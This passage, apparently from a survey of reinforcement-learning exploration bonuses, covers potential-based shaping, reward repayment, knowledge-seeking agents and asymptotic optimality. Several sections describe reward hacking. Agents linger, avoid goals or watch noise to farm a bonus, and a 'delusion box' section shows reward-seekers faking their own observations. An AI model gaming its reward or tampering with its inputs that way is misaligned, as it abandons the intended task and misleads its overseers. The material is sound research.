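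Merging too much creates the opposite problem. Kandemir and Çelikok describe an agent that repeatedly lands at random in one of two states, each with a different action that is most likely to lead to a reward. If the agent gives both states the same label, it predicts its own labels almost perfectly. No exploration rule that uses only these labels can reveal the mistake, because the labels don't distinguish the two states. The agent's information bonus can fade to zero while it keeps losing reward in every episode.

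The bonus weight can also hide a preference. If a designer uses a higher weight in one room than in another, the first room becomes more attractive, whatever formula the bonus uses. Even a single weight interacts with the task reward. If the designer starts counting each coin as ten points instead of one but keeps the same weight, the bonus is unchanged and still meets the definition, but it has only a tenth of its former influence. Scaling the weight with the rewards would preserve the agent's behaviour but make the bonus depend on the task reward. A designer therefore can't keep the bonus strictly independent and also prevent the units of reward from affecting behaviour.

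### Curiosity about observations

The lamp is a small version of a problem that Kandemir and Çelikok prove can be severe. Their agent chooses between an action that always leads to the same observation and a slightly worse action that leads at random to one of many. The agent knows that all these observations mean the same thing for the task, and it knows every reward and how each action affects the task. It only has left to learn how often each of the equivalent observations appears.

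If the bonus includes novelty about observations, the agent prefers the worse action, whose novelty stays above 0.09 nats until the number of observations reaches at least half the number of possibilities. With 2,000 possible observations, a loss of 0.05 coins per episode and a weight of one coin per nat, an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action chooses the worse one in each of the first 1,000 episodes and loses 50 coins in total. The bonus eventually fades, but the agent may not run long enough to benefit. Taking the square root of the novelty does not solve the problem unless the weight is very small.

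Agents whose bonus leaves out this part of the model behave the same however many observations there are. An agent that judges its representation by how well that representation predicts task reward also avoids the trap. Kandemir and Çelikok conclude that task reward is the better guide when an agent must learn which observations to treat as equivalent. A designer can therefore have good reason to use preferences to choose what the model represents, even if the bonus ignores them.

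### Bonuses that do not depend on representation

If the choice of categories can act as a preference, a designer could look for a bonus that stays the same across different descriptions of the same world. Information gain has this property in a limited sense. It is the same whether the model stores a lever's payoff rate or its odds, because either number determines the other.

In *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity*, Nedergaard and Morales (2026) look for every bonus with a stronger form of this property. They start with bonuses that depend only on a probability density p at the agent's current state, and impose two conditions. First, the bonus must not change when the density moves forward by one step of the agent's interaction with its environment. This requires p to be the *occupancy*, which in a finite world is the share of time the agent spends in each state.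 Second, summarising the states must leave the total bonus unchanged if no information is lost, and increase it otherwise.

They prove that the bonus must then be a strictly concave function of 1/p, meaning that its graph always bends downwards. Two familiar bonuses have this form. The square root, 1/√p, corresponds to count-based exploration, and the logarithm, −ln p, corresponds to a method for spreading the agent's time evenly over all states.

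The result depends on how the designer measures the size of a state. Suppose an agent spends a tenth of its time in one room, and the room earns a bonus of 1/√0.1, or 3.16. The designer then divides the room into ten squares, and the agent spends 1 per cent of its time in each. If every square counts as a full state, the bonus rises to 1/√0.01, or 10. It stays at 3.16 only if each square counts as a tenth of a state. The theorem takes this measure of size as given, so the designer can still favour a room by describing it in more detail.

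A more serious limitation for a fading bonus is that occupancy measures relative frequency. A state that takes up a tenth of the agent's time receives a bonus of 3.16 after 100 steps and the same bonus after a million, while the count bonus 1/√n falls from 0.32 to 0.003 over the same period. Nedergaard and Morales give an example in which the agent can move freely between two states, one that gives a coin per step and one that gives nothing. With the logarithmic bonus and a weight of 1, the best policy for the combined reward spends 27 per cent of its time in the state that gives nothing, however much the agent already knows, so the bonus is a hidden reward by the definition used here.

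The theory also doesn't determine the exact function, which has to be chosen by experiment, and Nedergaard and Morales leave the choice of state representation to future work. If the agent sees only part of its state, a bonus based on observations is equivalent to one based on states only when the observations lose no relevant information. The theorem therefore narrows the choice of formula, but the designer still influences what the agent finds interesting.

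### When the unknown is the task reward itself

The definition of independence assumes that the task reward can change while the agent's history stays the same. The assumption holds for the levers, because the agent sees coins and blanks and the designer decides which to reward. It fails if the agent has to learn the task reward from experience, for instance from scores a person gives its work, because a different task reward would produce different scores and so a different history.

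Keeping the scores fixed does not help, because the agent learns about the true reward only through them. Any bonus it can compute would then count as independent of preferences, even one equal to the average score so far.

A stricter test is to swap good and bad in both the scores and the prior, and require the bonus to stay the same. Information gain passes because it is 0.047 nats both with 3 good scores and 7 bad ones and with 7 good and 3 bad. The average score fails because it changes from 0.3 to 0.7. This test can be automated.

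Passing this test does not make the agent indifferent to where the scores come from. In Peterson and Verstynen's experiments, the agent remembered only the levers' payoff rates, so it was curious only about reward. In a larger world, such a bonus would draw the agent towards places where it receives scores and give it no reason to explore elsewhere.

The alternative is to leave the task reward out of the bonus. Kandemir and Çelikok do this by computing novelty only for transitions and estimating rewards with a simple average. But a bonus for learning about transitions doesn't encourage the agent to find out which of two familiar rooms gives more reward. Their agents therefore start by assuming that any action they have not tried yields the maximum reward. In their model, trying an action once in a given state is enough to correct this assumption if its reward there never varies. If the reward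 does vary, a single unlucky result can make a good action look bad, as it did with the right lever, and the transition bonus may not lead the agent to try it again.

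## Bonuses that cancel out of the return

A bonus can change which policy is best even if its formula ignores preferences. A designer can prevent this by making the total bonus the same for every policy. The agent still receives bonuses along the way, but they don't favor any policy overall.

### The cancelling sum

The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and pays the agent a bonus of

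F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding such a bonus leaves the best policies unchanged. For example, let γ be 0.9, and let an agent walk from a starting square with potential 1 through a corridor with potential 2 and a doorway with potential 4 to an exit with potential 0, where the episode ends.

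| Step | Bonus | Discounted bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Start to corridor | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Corridor to doorway | 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6 | 1.44 |
| Doorway to exit | 0.9 × 0 − 4 = −4 | −3.24 |
| Total | | −1.00 |

An agent that stands still for two steps and then leaves by a side exit, which also has potential 0, receives −0.1, −0.1 and −1. The discounted total is again −1.

The totals match because each potential along the way enters the sum twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves. After discounting, the two are equal and cancel. Over T steps, this leaves

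γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The starting potential is the same for every policy. The end term is zero if every final state has potential zero. In an endless game, it vanishes if the potentials are bounded, because γᵀ shrinks to zero. If the main exit had a potential of 5, the first route would earn a total of 2.65 instead of −1, and the agent would have a reason to prefer that exit regardless of the task reward.

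Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of extra rewards to bonuses that do not have this form. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe a football-playing robot that received a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling the task reward, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. Bahrpeyma points out that people sometimes read too much into this result. It means that no other form is safe in every environment, but a different bonus can still be harmless in a particular one.

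### Potentials over what the agent knows

Information gain depends on the agent's belief, so a potential over physical states cannot express it. Lidayan and colleagues solve this by treating learning as a decision problem. Each state in this problem consists of the physical state and the whole history of observations, actions and rewards. A learning algorithm is then a policy, because it chooses an action for each history. The best algorithm maximises expected discounted reward, accounting for the reward it gives up while learning.

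In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed, where eating gives 21 points per step. Walking to a nearby bush loses it 5 points. There is a 10 per cent chance that eating at the bush gives 150 points per step; otherwise it gives nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, staying on the weed for ever is worth 420 points. Checking the bush, and returning if it is empty, is worth about 600, so the best algorithm explores without any bonus.

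In this larger problem, a potential-based bonus has the form

F(hₜ) = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁),

where hₜ is the history up to step t and φ can depend on anything in it, including how certain the agent has become. Lidayan and colleagues prove that every bonus of this form preserves the best learning algorithm, and that no other form does so in every problem. The proof that it preserves the best algorithm uses the same cancelling sum. For the converse, take a bonus that pays 0.2 coins more for some action than the potential-based form allows. One can then construct a world in which a second action pays 0.1 coins more than the first, and nothing else separates them. The excess bonus makes the worse action look better by 0.1 coins. The count bonus and novelty both fail in some world of this kind.

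The guarantee extends to algorithms that are only nearly optimal. If an algorithm comes within 0.01 coins of the best possible total with the bonus, it is also within 0.01 coins of the best possible task reward. For a planner that looks only k steps ahead, the loss is at most

2γᵏ(φ_max + R_max γ/(1 − γ)),

where φ_max and R_max are the largest sizes of the potential and the task reward. If both are 1 and γ is 0.9, looking 50 steps ahead limits the loss to about 0.1 coins, out of a possible total of 10.

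Potentials that change during training may fail to cancel when a program stores past steps and learns from them again later, as many do. The sum cancels only if the potential on arriving in a state equals the potential on leaving it. Bahrpeyma warns that updating a stored step's arrival potential but keeping its old departure potential breaks this match. Recomputing both from the current potential restores the correct form, but the learner's reward then changes slightly after every update.

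### Information gain and discounting

A designer can reward certainty by setting φ to −H, where H is the entropy of the agent's belief over its possible models. Without discounting (γ = 1), the bonus is then Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ, the drop in entropy. By the chain rule for information, the average drop equals the expected information gain. Lidayan and colleagues therefore describe information gain as potential-based when γ = 1.

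When γ is below 1, the potential-based bonus is

Hₜ₋₁ − γHₜ = (Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ) + (1 − γ)Hₜ.

The first part is the information gain, and the second rewards the agent for its remaining uncertainty. The table compares the discounted totals for an agent with one fifty-fifty question, which is 0.693 nats of uncertainty, when γ is 0.9.

| When the agent learns the answer | Total information gain | Total potential-based bonus |
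|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Tenth step | 0.268 | 0.693 |
| Never | 0 | 0.693 |

An agent that never learns the answer receives a bonus of 0.069 at every step, and these bonuses eventually add up to the same total. Ordinary information gain favours learning early. Designers usually want it for that reason, but this preference can change the best policy.

Setting γ to 1 does not fully solve the problem, because the end term no longer shrinks. An agent that learns the answer receives 0.693 nats in total, while one that never learns it receives nothing. Each bonus has the right form, but the total still depends on how much the agent has learned by the end. The designer could make the totals equal only by setting the final potential to the same value for every policy, which would cancel the bonus for learning.

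### Potentials that only rise

A second theorem by Lidayan and colleagues covers the more common arrangement in which an algorithm tries out a policy for an episode, learns from it and then chooses another. What the agent has learned carries over, so the potential does not return to zero when an episode ends. Over an episode of N steps, the bonus adds up to

γᴺφ(history at the end) − φ(history at the start).

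The policy for that episode affects only the first term. The theorem requires that φ never falls during training and never exceeds some fixed limit. Then, for any tolerance ε, after some point in training, a policy that maximizes task reward plus bonus is within ε of the best for task reward alone.

The reason is that a quantity that only rises and has a ceiling must eventually almost stop rising. From then on, the agent's policies can gain almost nothing from it. The theorem does not estimate when this happens or show that the algorithm will find the best policy.

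Episodes must also have equal length. With φ fixed at 10 and γ = 0.99, the end term is 3.66 after 100 steps and 1.34 after 200, so the agent could gain 2.3 coins by finishing early. Lidayan and colleagues correct for this by adding, at the last step, the bonuses the agent would have received if the episode had run to full length with no new experience.

They list information gain among the bonuses that naturally meet the theorem's conditions, but certainty measured as negative entropy, −H, can break both conditions. Suppose a lever pays either 10 or 90 per cent of the time, and the agent gives the lower rate a probability of 0.9, so its entropy is 0.325 nats. If the lever pays, the two rates become equally likely and the entropy rises to 0.693. The potential drops from −0.325 to −0.693, even though the agent has learned something. Entropy falls on average, because the more likely outcome,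 no payout, would reduce it to 0.066 nats, but the theorem requires a potential that never falls.

The other condition fails when the agent considers every payoff rate between 0 and 1, because its certainty can then grow without limit. The theorem does not apply in that case, but this failure may matter less in practice. After 100,000 pulls of a lever, another 200 add only about 0.001 nats, so the bonus has little influence on how the agent uses that lever.

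A designer can repair both faults by limiting the agent to a finite list of candidate rates and using the highest certainty reached so far as the potential. The agent then gets no penalty when a surprising observation lowers its certainty, and no bonus for regaining that certainty until it exceeds the previous maximum. However, the bonus no longer equals information gain.

### Tests on levers and a car

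Lidayan and colleagues tested the first theorem by training a neural network to be a good learner. In each game, the network faced two new levers, one that paid 10 per cent of the time and one that paid 90 per cent, and had ten pulls to find the better one and use it. An outer training process adjusted the network over many games, and only this process received the bonus. The potential was the number of times the network had pulled whichever lever had paid first.

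Training at first produced networks that switched levers too often. With the potential-based bonus, training corrected this sooner than without a bonus and still reached the best strategy. With the pull count itself as the bonus, training settled on a network that stuck too firmly with the first lever that gave a reward. Even if that was the 10 per cent lever, the network could get more bonus by pulling it again, whatever the outcome. The results are averages over ten training runs per method.

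In another experiment, one lever of 100 paid 10 coins and the rest paid nothing. The agent used DQN, which trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action, and sometimes chose levers at random to explore. The potential was the number of different levers tried so far, which never falls and cannot exceed 100. Over 32 runs, agents with a bonus based on this potential tried more levers on average than agents without one, and they still converged on the lever that paid.

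Agents with an *entropy bonus* instead kept switching between the paying lever and others. Their bonus was ten times the entropy of their last ten pulls. If the entropy is in nats, cycling through ten different levers earns a bonus of 23 per pull, plus an average of one coin if the paying lever is among them. Pulling only the paying lever earns 10 coins per pull and no bonus.

The third experiment used Mountain Car, in which the car loses one point per step until it reaches the goal at the top of a hill. Episodes last at most 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a standard method for neural-network policies, and compared three bonuses over ten runs each.

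| Bonus | Result |
|---|---|
| Current distance from the valley floor | Agents avoided the goal so that they could keep collecting the bonus |
| Potential equal to current distance | Agents were not misled, but did not learn faster |
| Potential equal to greatest distance so far, smoothed | Agents explored further and learned to reach the goal sooner |

The middle version may have failed to help because the car lost bonus whenever it rolled back to build up speed. The greatest distance so far doesn't fall when the car rolls back. The researchers smoothed this distance because the car sometimes set a record by chance before it had learned to get that far reliably.

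None of these potentials measured the entropy of a belief, though a smaller test with a noisy television came closer. The test had eight rooms in a row, with a reward in the last one and a "television" near the start that moved the agent at random between two rooms. With a large enough prediction-error bonus, the agent reliably stayed at the television and earned almost no task reward.

Lidayan and colleagues replaced this bonus with two potential-based ones. The first used a fixed model's prediction error for each room, so the agent gained by entering an unfamiliar room and lost by leaving it. The second used the best accuracy the agent's own model had reached so far on a fixed set of moves, again smoothed. Watching random changes can't improve that accuracy forever. Agents with the new bonuses found the reward sooner than agents without any bonus and did not get stuck at the television.

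### Repaying the bonus at the end of an episode

Choosing a good potential takes some thought, and many existing bonuses do not come with one. Forbes and colleagues found a way to convert almost any bonus automatically. The agent receives it as usual until the last step of the episode, when the program subtracts everything paid so far. Because a coin at the last step counts for less than a coin earlier on, the program has to subtract more than it paid out. With γ = 0.9 and bonuses of 0.5 and 0.3 on the first two steps of a three-step episode, the last payment is

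−(0.5/0.9² + 0.3/0.9) = −0.95.

After discounting, this is −0.77, which exactly offsets the 0.5 and 0.27 that the agent received earlier.

At any point in the episode, the amount still to be subtracted from the return for past bonuses therefore depends only on those bonuses, and the agent's next action cannot change it. This argument assumes that the bonus at each step does not depend on later actions. Bonuses based on counts, prediction error or information gain from past data satisfy this assumption, but most forms of empowerment do not, because they depend partly on what the agent does next.

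Deducting the bonuses later also misleads the agent for a while. If the bonuses are always positive, the early parts of an episode look good and the end looks very bad, even when the goal is at the end. To reduce this effect, Forbes and colleagues subtract the average bonus from each bonus, so that the bonuses and the deductions both average zero.

They then generalise the method so that the program can subtract each bonus from the reward at any later time, all at once or in parts, as long as it subtracts the full bonus by the end of the episode and never before adding it. They prove that this *generalised reward matching* covers every potential-based bonus that preserves the best policies in episodes of finite length. In their experiments, the program subtracts each bonus after a fixed delay of D steps or at the end of the episode, whichever comes first, so a delay of zero is the same as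 having no bonus.

### MiniGrid and the cliff

Forbes and colleagues first tested these methods in MiniGrid DoorKey, a small maze where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The original bonus was α/n, where n is the number of visits to a square in the current episode, counted separately with and without the key. This bonus gives the agent a reason to linger. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, waiting one step lowers the discounted value of the one-point goal reward by at most 0.005, while waiting on a square the agent has visited twice earns 0.025/3, or about 0.008.

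The table shows the results with these values, under which the bonus distorted the best policy most often. Each row is from one training run of 10 million steps, with 16 copies of the maze running in parallel.

| Bonus | Training steps before convergence | Average steps to finish after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | did not converge | 635 |
| Not repaid | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | did not converge | 635 |
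| Repaid at the end, average subtracted | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| Repaid after 10 steps, average subtracted | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Repaid after 1 step | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
| Repaid after 1 step, average subtracted | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

The original bonus helped the agent find the goal, but the agent took longer than necessary to reach it. Repaying the bonus after ten steps led to much faster training and shorter routes. All the repaid bonuses have the same guarantee about the best policy, yet their results ranged from the shortest routes in the table to complete failure, so such a guarantee gives little indication of what an agent will learn in a limited time.

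Forbes and colleagues used Cliff Walking to test whether repayment can stop an unhelpful bonus from doing harm. In this task, the agent must cross a grid to a goal without stepping off a cliff along the bottom edge. The shortest safe path takes 13 steps. They used random network distillation for the bonus and made its second network learn slowly, because a bonus that faded to zero would have become harmless without repayment.

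Agents without a bonus found the best route in about 500 episodes. Agents with the unmodified bonus needed about 4,000 to earn similar rewards, and their final routes were still slightly too long. Repaying the bonus after one step led to the best route in all ten runs, with or without subtracting the average. Repaying it after ten steps without subtracting the average did noticeably worse. On a grid 50 squares long, the final routes differed by at most about one step on average, so this test did little to distinguish the methods.

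### Long episodes

Deducting the bonus at the end is unworkable in long episodes. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an episode can last 4,500 steps. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of one point at the start requires a deduction of about 10¹⁹ points at the end. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found that such deductions made the agent stand still almost from the start of training, so it never earned any task reward. Deducting the bonus after one step worked best of the delays they tried, but it still did worse than the unmodified bonus.

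They also tried reducing the bonus on a fixed schedule, so that it reached zero halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its performance fell sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. Unlike a bonus based on information gain, the schedule did not depend on how much the agent still had to learn.

The paper's method adjusts a bonus only when the bonus would change whether an action looks better or worse than the current policy. It estimates future task reward and future bonus separately. Suppose the current policy is worth 5 coins of task reward and 1 of bonus, and another action is worth 4 coins of task reward and 3 of bonus. The other action has the higher total, 7 against 6, although it is worse for the task, so the method cuts its bonus to just under 2. If an action is at least as good as the current policy for the task but its bonus makes it look worse,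 the method raises the bonus.

This lets the total bonus depend on what the agent does, which no potential-based bonus allows. For example, a bonus equal to the task reward is safe but not potential-based, because doubling every reward leaves the best policy the same. The method is consistent with the proofs that only potential-based bonuses are safe in every environment, because it adjusts the bonus to the task values in each one. This adjustment also means that the method is not preference-blind.

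The proof assumes accurate value estimates and a learning algorithm that never settles on a policy that a small change would clearly improve. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, with 20 runs per version, every modified version scored higher on average than the unmodified bonus. The difference was statistically significant only for a version that introduced the correction gradually to allow for poor value estimates early in training.

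### Information that outlasts an episode

Lidayan and colleagues have a different objection to repayment. An agent that works out a lever's payoff rate in one episode still knows it in the next, so the information keeps some of its value when the episode ends. Taking back the whole bonus treats the agent as if it had forgotten everything. They instead let the potential carry over, so the agent starts each episode with the credit for what it has learned.

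Resetting the potential to zero when an episode ends preserves the best policies in every episode. Carrying it over gives a weaker guarantee, because the potential can distort the agent's choices until it has almost stopped rising. Whether to reset it depends on whether what the agent learned still applies in the next episode. In their two-lever experiment, Lidayan and colleagues reset the potential to zero after the tenth pull, because the next game used new levers and the old information was no longer useful.

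### Why a neutral bonus helps only an imperfect learner

If every policy receives the same total bonus, an agent that correctly adds up all its future rewards has no reason to change its behaviour. A cancelling bonus can help only an agent that responds to the early bonuses before it accounts for the later deductions.

In the experiment with 100 levers, where γ = 0.9, trying a new lever earns 0.9 more bonus than repeating an old one. It also raises the potential by 1, which lowers the bonus by 0.1 on every later step. Those deductions add up to 0.9 after discounting, so the net gain is zero. A learner that hasn't yet learned about the deductions tries more levers, as the designer intended.

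Forbes and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the agent being slow to discover that the bonus is worthless in the long run. Repaying the bonus at the end of the episode makes this hard to discover, so the bonus can guide the agent in the meantime. They suggest that an agent in an easier problem may discover it too soon. In their MiniGrid test with γ = 0.99, the agent took 1.67 million steps to converge when the bonus was repaid at the end with the average subtracted, compared with 1.46 million with the unmodified bonus and 2.95 million with no bonus.

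Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that, when estimates are stored in a table, a learner with a fixed potential-based bonus makes the same updates as a learner without the bonus whose estimates start at the potentials. The two learners behave identically under many common rules for choosing actions, including always taking the action with the highest estimate. The bonus therefore acts as a first guess, which experience gradually overrides. The equivalence does not hold for potentials that change during training, such as those based on a belief.

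Many learning algorithms plan as if they will never revise their beliefs. A caterpillar that plans this way compares staying on the weed forever, worth 420 points, with staying at the bush forever, worth 280, and never leaves the weed. It overlooks checking the bush and coming back, which is worth 600. A bonus for gathering information can make up for this oversight, though a perfect planner does not need one.

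A perfect planner can also choose not to explore, and a bonus that cancels out of the return cannot change that choice. With γ = 0.5, staying on the weed is worth 42 points and checking the bush only 13.6. Any potential-based bonus adds the same amount to both figures, so the caterpillar stays on the weed and never finds out whether the bush has better food. An ordinary information-gain bonus would make it check the bush if the bonus weight were above about 175 points per nat. A designer who wants such an agent to explore has to use a bonus that does not cancel, and accept that the agent will give up some expected task reward.

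## What a vanishing bonus can still cause

A bonus that fades to zero stops influencing new choices, but it cannot undo old ones.

### The one-way door

An agent is in a room where every step pays 1 coin. A door leads to a second room and locks for good once the agent has gone through. Every step in the second room pays 0.8 coins, and the room has 30 levers that the agent has never tried. Each lever sometimes lights a lamp, which has no effect on the coins. The agent knows all this except how often each lever works, so the task gives it no reason to enter the second room.

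With γ = 0.9, staying is worth 10 coins and the second room is worth 8, so entering loses 2. Each lever starts with counts of (1, 1), so its first pull has a novelty of 0.193 nats. With a bonus weight of 2, that is 0.386 coins. If the agent pulls a new lever at each step, the first pulls have a discounted total of

0.386 × (1 − 0.9³⁰)/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 3.7 coins.

This is more than the loss, so the agent goes through the door. After it has pulled each lever 1,000 times, the bonus has fallen to about 0.001 coins per pull, but the agent still loses 0.2 coins at every step and cannot go back.

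The bonus is vanishing and preference-blind, but it isn't policy-preserving. Someone inspecting the agent late in the run would find nothing wrong, because by then the bonus is close to zero and the agent is doing as well as possible in the second room.

A lower weight would have prevented the mistake. If only the first pull of each lever is counted, the agent enters when the weight is above about 1.08. A higher discount factor also helps. With γ = 0.999, entering loses 200 coins, while the total bonus from all 30 levers cannot exceed about 80. The permanent loss grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), but the total bonus from a fixed set of levers grows only logarithmically. A potential-based bonus with a bounded potential would give the agent no added reason to enter at any weight, since its total is the same whether or not the agent goes through the door.

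### Novelty that never runs out

Suppose the second room instead contains a machine that makes a new lever at every step, each with its own unknown rate. Each lever's novelty still falls as the agent pulls it, but the agent never has to pull the same lever twice. It can collect 0.8 coins of task reward and 0.386 of bonus at every step, forever, which is more than the 1 coin per step it gets in the first room. Making the agent more patient no longer prevents this, because with γ = 0.999 the new levers are worth 386 coins of bonus against a loss of 200 coins of task reward. The agent would keep using the machine even if the door stayed open.

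The earlier limits on total information gain do not apply, because they assume either a fixed set of states and actions or a prior with finite entropy.

The bonus can even grow if an agent can build more complicated levers. Sun and colleagues describe an endless row of levers in which lever n has n possible outcomes. With a prior worth one imaginary observation in total, the exact formula gives the first pull of lever n a novelty of about ln n − 1 nats, which is 3.6 for 100 outcomes and 5.9 for 1,000.

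This can matter even in a finite world, because an agent that can mix chemicals or breed plants can produce more new situations than it will ever have time to study. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau described one limit in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. An agent can't put new knowledge into the world itself, because it already knows what it would put there. If it writes down a number and reads it back, it learns nothing. This limit doesn't apply to the lever machine, because the agent can't predict the rate of the next lever.

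If all the new levers share one rate, a designer can solve the problem by using a single count for all of them. If the rates differ, the agent can learn their distribution, but each new lever still has its own rate to discover. The designer could then give a bonus only for learning about the distribution, and that bonus would fade. As with the coloured lamp, the designer would have to decide in advance which facts are worth learning.

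### Agents that seek only information

Some researchers have studied agents that have no task reward for the search for information to distort. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) placed the first such agent halfway between two idealised systems, Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Solomonoff induction predicts by weighing every computer program that could have produced the data, giving shorter programs more weight. AIXI uses the same kind of prediction to maximise reward.

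Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), give the knowledge-seeking agent's utility as

u(h) = −ρ(h),

where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of all the worlds that are consistent with the history h. The agent tries to make this as small as possible at a fixed number of steps into the future, which means ruling out as many worlds as it can.

Suppose there are eight equally likely worlds. An action with the same result in all of them leaves ρ at 1. An action that separates one world from the other seven gives an average ρ of (7/8)² + (1/8)², or about 0.78. An action that splits the worlds in half gives 0.5, so the agent prefers it.

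Orseau proved that, for certain ways of weighting the future, the agent's behaviour converges to the best possible exploration. But this version works only in deterministic worlds. Orseau acknowledged to Muehlhauser that it suffers from the noisy-television problem in random ones. In *AIXIjs*, Aslanides (2017) demonstrated the problem on a grid with a source of random observations next to the starting square. Two agents that sought improbable observations stopped exploring and watched the noise, while an agent that sought information gain ignored it.

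That third agent follows the design that Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, created for random worlds. Its utility is the expected information gain over its remaining lifetime,

Σ w(ν) KL[ ν ‖ ξ ].

The sum runs over the possible worlds ν, and w(ν) is the agent's current probability for each. The divergence compares that world's predictions with the average prediction ξ. This is the mutual information from the earlier sections, applied to a list of whole worlds instead of a payoff rate. If every world is deterministic, the mutual information equals the entropy of the average prediction, because each world's predictions have no entropy to subtract.

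Orseau and colleagues prove that their agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) points out that a Bayesian agent that seeks reward, by contrast, generally learns only about the actions it does take. This is how lock-out can persist. Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. The agent can learn nothing in a trap where every action has the same result, but it has to recognise the trap to avoid it for this reason.

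These results assume that the true world is on the agent's list. They cover how well the agent learns, but not what happens to the rest of the world while it learns. The agent also cannot be run as defined. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* proves that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on a nearly optimal action, but in general there is no way to tell when it has settled.

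### Would such an agent deceive its own senses?

Ring and Orseau imagined giving an agent a *delusion box*, a programmable device between the world and the agent's sensors that can replace any observation with another. They argued that most agents would misuse it:

- An agent that seeks reward would make the box display the maximum reward.
- An agent that seeks a goal would display whatever observations count as success.
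- An agent that seeks correct predictions would display something it could always predict.

For the reward-seeker, they calculated that this happens at the latest once the agent thinks the box exists with probability above 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.8, the threshold is 83 per cent.

The knowledge-seeking agent has no such shortcut. Suppose it knows that it has a box and that 64 worlds are possible outside it. It also knows what it has programmed the box to display, so it would see the same thing in all 64 worlds and could rule none of them out. It can only rule out worlds using observations from outside the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent would not keep using the box.

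They present this as an argument, not a theorem. It concerns an agent that already knows the true world and acts to maximise the information a learner would gain, and they expect a real learner to behave similarly. The 2011 utility can also fail in another way, since Orseau accepts that watching a noisy television forever could count as self-deception. The 2013 utility removes the attraction to noise. Both versions assume unlimited computing power. An agent with less could program the box to display digits of a long calculation that it could not predict, and might treat them as discoveries about the world.

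Orseau suggested to Muehlhauser, with some hesitation, that seeking knowledge may be the only non-trivial goal that an agent cannot fake. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* instead proposes defining the agent's utility over its learned model of the world. Tampering with a sensor does not improve the world as the model represents it. This approach requires an accurate model, but an agent without one will have simpler problems, such as misidentifying objects.

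The argument gives little assurance about an agent that combines an information bonus with a task reward. The task reward gives the agent the usual incentive to use the box, and the bonus counteracts that incentive less and less as it fades.

### Why guaranteed optimality is dangerous

A smaller weight would have kept the agent from going through the one-way door. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a more general result that holds whatever the weight. It applies to any agent guaranteed to eventually act optimally in every computable world, meaning every world whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

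In this setting, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is a weighted average of its future rewards. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable world, the gap between its value and the best value available from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. This requirement is modest because it compares the agent only with what is still possible from its current position. An agent stuck behind the one-way door can still meet it by eventually doing as well as possible in the second room.

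The main assumption, called *No Heaven*, is that nothing the agent can do in the true world leads to a value approaching 1, which would mean nearly maximal rewards forever. The proof has two steps.

The first step is to show that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it has pulled a dangerous-looking lever ten times and decides never to pull it again. There is another computable world that has looked the same so far, but where the eleventh pull leads to maximal rewards forever. If the agent sticks to its decision, it will never find out which world it is in, and in the second one it will always fall short of the best value. The agent's guarantee covers that world too, so it has to pull the lever again. The same reasoning applies to every computable plan of any fixed length, starting from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

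The second step is simple probability. If each attempt at a plan has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, the agent's chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 37 per cent after 1,000 attempts and less than 0.005 per cent after 10,000. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if it stops getting opportunities to try the plan.

Under the theorem, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent, with probability 1. When the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it became unable to destroy itself. A second theorem gives a similar result for agents whose gap shrinks only on average over time. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could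 fly if he jumped from a great enough height, and because he never tried it, he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful.

Exploration that fades does not avoid the problem. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduces an agent called Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to gain more information. Cohen and colleagues report that Inq's exploration probability tends to zero, yet it still tries everything infinitely often, even in worlds that have a heaven. This is possible because probabilities that tend to zero can still add up to infinity, and so can a fading bonus.

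The theorem does not cover worlds where the agent can recover from any mistake, as much of reinforcement learning theory assumes it can. It gives no timescale, so destruction could come long after the agent's practical use has ended. It also does not apply when the designer can rule out some worlds in advance, such as those where a deadly lever leads to paradise.

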